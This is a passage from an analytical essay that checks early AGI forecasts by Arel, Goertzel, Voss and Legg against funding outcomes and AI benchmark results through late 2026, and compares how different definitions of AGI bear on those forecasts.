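There is no public sign that anyone gave Arel $10 million to build an AGI. Investors were evidently willing to pay for his skills, but for narrow products. Binatix reportedly used its deep learning to trade in financial markets. In 2015 Arel co-founded Osaro, which came to sell software that helps warehouse robot arms recognise and pick up goods. Osaro raised about $30 million in 2021, three times what he had wanted for human-level AGI, but Arel had moved on by then. In 2019 McDonald's bought his next company, which took spoken orders at drive-throughs. In 2024 Salesforce bought the one after that, which also worked on voice software.

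Vicarious comes closer to a test of the forecasts. Its stated aim at the start was general intelligence, and it raised well over $100 million from backers including Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but it too ended up programming warehouse robots. In 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, bought it for a reported $100 million, and DeepMind hired Dileep George and some of his researchers. The sale came after twelve years, and investors who had been willing to wait fifteen probably lost money.

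DeepMind had reportedly raised at least $50 million before Google bought it in January 2014, for between $400 million and $650 million according to press reports. Google then spent far more than any of the founders had asked for. DeepMind's published accounts show losses of more than £1.2 billion from 2017 to 2019, and at the 2019 rate the company lost the equivalent of Arel's $10 million about every six days.

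By the date when Arel and Goertzel expected human-level AGI, DeepMind had spent more than a hundred times Arel's $10 million budget on that goal. Like Arel, it relied mainly on deep learning and reinforcement learning, and it employed some of the best researchers in the field. It produced AlphaGo, but nothing close to the intelligence of a human adult. If Arel's claim was that $10 million and the ideas of 2009 were enough for any team, DeepMind's experience counts heavily against it.

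Goertzel can argue that DeepMind spent its money on the wrong design. According to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020), he thought that Google and Microsoft, which was backing OpenAI, were wasting resources on "intellectual dead ends". His own chance came in December 2017, when SingularityNET, a company he had founded to run a marketplace for AI programs, raised $36 million in about a minute by selling digital tokens. That was more than he had asked for in 2009 to fund a decade of work.

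This was an imperfect test too. The buyers paid in a cryptocurrency that lost most of its value over the following year, and they were paying for the marketplace as well as research. The money also came eight years late. If Goertzel's ten years start when the money arrived, they end in December 2027. But his system hasn't made the steady progress one would hope for eight or nine years into a ten-year plan, and in 2020 he again said he could reach strong AI in five to seven years with "reasonable funding".

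He also defends the forecast with a looser condition. When Shapira suggested in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that he had been about a decade too early, Goertzel answered, much as he had in 2009, that the ten years had depended on people really trying. In his view, humanity didn't try until ChatGPT arrived, and now huge companies and governments do. Shapira accepted this too easily, because in 2009 Goertzel had put the cost at $3 million a year. An effort that takes the largest companies in the world is a different condition. If AGI really needed that much, the original forecast was wrong about the cost, which was what made it interesting to investors.

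Voss's venture had the least money of the five, as far as public records show. *The Path to General Artificial Intelligence* reports Voss as saying that he started with about twelve people and spent some six years on research before selling a product. Customers for Aigo.ai's chatbot include the flower seller 1-800-Flowers, according to Morhardt. Voss had never said how much money he needed, so his forecast remains untested.

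### Where AI stands in late 2026

In 2011 an interviewer asked Legg what milestone would make him expect human-level AI within five years. He said we would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it saw and carry its understanding from one game to another. ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, is a fair approximation of this. It consists of short, unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

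According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored about 0.5 percent when the test was released. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent in September. Astra reached 99.9 percent with software that OpenAI had designed to help it manage its notes. OpenAI said its model had saturated the test, meaning that the test could no longer measure improvement. The foundation considers 63 percent the fair score to compare with other models, and it said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

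METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to work. It records how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 it put this "time horizon" at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer. The horizon has been doubling about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. At that rate, 16 hours would become 128 a year later, or about three working weeks.

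In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. They included much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially at some work but were weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where a computer can't check the answer.

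Two other sources also suggest that models do worse at real work than on tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that models could handle only much shorter tasks in that work than METR's chart would suggest, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. Real work is messier than a test, and test designers tend to choose tasks that a computer can mark.

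But AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR examined this at Anthropic, and Zvi summarizes its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check all of this, since Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the process down.

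The most striking results are in mathematics, where a mathematician working with an AI may have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Under Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight, such a proof would be one of the hardest things to put a date on. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof he had prepared with Claude, according to the business publication Inc. Russia. It has more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished a series of independent checks a week later, and the proof passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not yet recognised it.

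Other results from the same two weeks are less certain. A physicist working with GPT-6 Astra published an 83-page approach to quantum gravity, which other physicists are still debating. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that in all this work, human researchers still chose the problems, suggested the first strategies and had to interpret the results.

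### The verdict under different definitions

Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have said that AGI is already here, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, but Legg told the *Financial Times* in September that this was premature. They can agree about what the models do and still disagree about whether AGI is here, because they define the term differently.

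| Meaning of strong AI or AGI | Reached by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| A program that literally has a mind (Searle) | No test of behaviour can decide |
| A system that takes on new tasks without reprogramming (the roadmap's first requirement) | Largely, for tasks done on a computer |
| A system that can do most paid jobs (Nilsson) | No |
| A system that does the cognitive tasks people typically can, with no weak spot that testers can find (Legg's "minimal AGI") | Probably not |
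| A system that can do everything any human mind has done (Hassabis) | No |

In 2011 the roadmap's researchers complained that Watson would need substantial reprogramming for each new field. A language model can now summarise a contract, plan a lesson and correct a program with only a written request for each. A founder who had promised only that within fifteen years would have been right.

Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder at DeepMind, has the most demanding definition in the table. Marcus, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as requiring "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", which for him includes inventing a theory like general relativity or a new style of art, as well as physical skill. The machine would have to propose a conjecture as deep as a famous one, not just solve one. Few individual adults could pass this test, so it is much stricter than what the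 founders meant by human level.

Definitions also explain much of the spread in current forecasts. The *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027 but, as Lee points out, doesn't define it. In July 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general one in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 for a system that beats the top tenth of professionals at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

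People with similar definitions still disagree. In October, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide) reported that Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, though in December 2025 he had said five to ten years. He has also admitted that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and economists pay attention. Marcus accepts Hassabis's strict definition but says that we won't see AGI this decade. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. By contrast, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think AI far beyond the human level could come as soon as 2027.

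Recent experience somewhat favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past eighteen months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen. But eighteen months is a short record, and it gives little evidence about abilities that nobody has learned to measure.

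### Legg's forecast at the halfway point

Legg's 2009 forecast put the probability of AGI arriving before the end of 2026 at almost exactly 50%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, he will be neither right nor wrong, because he thought it was as likely as not.

This counts against him a little when set beside the Oxford conference of 2011, whose participants gave a median of 10 percent for AGI by 2028. They gave its absence in 2026 a probability of at least 90 percent, and Legg gave it about 50, so the evidence favours them by less than two to one. If AGI arrived in 2027 or 2028, it would favour Legg much more strongly. His curve puts about 12 percent on those two years, and theirs might put 2 percent there, which makes six to one. (The Oxford definition was more demanding than Legg's, so the comparison is rough.)

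In 2023 Legg told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he expected AGI around 2028, and in March 2024 he stood by a 50-50 chance by that year, as ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* reported. He has since applied that figure to "minimal AGI", a machine that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, so his forecast has changed more than the figure suggests. To qualify, a system must first pass a broad set of such tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its details must search for months without finding a weak point. "Full AGI", which includes the rarest human achievements, would follow three to six years later.

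The date looks the same as in 2009, when his mean was 2028. But someone who kept the old curve and learned only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026 would have to spread the remaining probability over later years. The chance of arrival by the end of 2028 would then be

(0.629 − 0.504) ÷ (1 − 0.504) ≈ 25%

where 0.629 and 0.504 are the probabilities that the old curve gives for arrival by the end of 2028 and of 2026. The new median would be the middle of 2031. Legg was still comfortable with 50 percent in September 2026, and in late November he raised it to 65 percent, Inc. Russia reports. So he isn't simply repeating an old number. He has seen enough progress to more than double the chance that his original forecast would now imply.

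The definition may explain part of that, since "minimal" AGI is easier to reach than full AGI, although in 2009 he was also talking about roughly human-level ability. If minimal AGI came in 2028 and full AGI three to six years later, both would fall within his 2009 range of 2018 to 2036. None of the other founders' original dates can still prove as accurate.

### The founders' latest dates

A familiar joke about AI is that it is always the same number of years away. Goertzel's record doesn't quite fit it.

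| When he said it | Human-level AGI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019, if funded | 10 |
| 2013 | 2025, if funded | 12 |
| 2020 | 2025 to 2027, if funded | 5 to 7 |
| Early 2024 | 2027 to 2032 | 3 to 8 |
| Late 2024 | 2027 to 2029 | 3 to 5 |
| January 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | 1 to 2 |
| Later in 2026 | About 2029 | 3 |

In 2020 he also gave a range of five to twenty years, without the condition about money. His first estimate of 2024 appears in Koetsier's *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, where he set the standard at "a really smart human on their best day". Al-Sibai's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts* reports that at a conference in Panama soon afterwards, he called 2029 or 2030 most likely. Later in 2024 he gave an estimate of three to five years in TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*. In the conversation with Shapira he said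 that AGI might come as early as 2027 or be delayed until about 2032.

Between 2009 and 2026, his predicted date for AGI moved from 2019 to 2029. It slipped by about seven months a year, so AGI got closer in his estimates, but at less than half the speed he expected. If the date kept slipping at that rate, it would arrive in about 2033, but it has hardly slipped since 2024. He also no longer makes the forecast depend on funding for his own project, since he now thinks that companies and governments are trying hard enough.

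His reasons have changed as well. In 2009 he was confident because he had a design. He later told Shapira that events were following the path Ray Kurzweil laid out in 2005, in which AI approaches the human level as computers approach the power of a brain, regardless of which software reaches it first. He still thinks that language models need other components and that he can reach human-level AI before the large companies do, but his predicted date no longer depends on either belief being right.

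The end date of Voss's ten-year forecast has moved later as the years have passed. By April 2014, the introduction to Danaylov's interview with him, *Peter Voss on AI* (2014), listed his "[revised] optimism" about the timing among its topics. Years later, he said in *The Path to General Artificial Intelligence* that AGI could take less than ten years if people put in enough effort. He prefers to estimate the money needed rather than the time, and he blames the success of deep learning for drawing support away from his kind of work. He also expected a start-up to build AGI first, because he thought the big companies were like oil tankers and would never turn toward the right approach. Those companies have since spent heavily on AI, but not on the approach he meant, so by his own account the ten-year period has not started.
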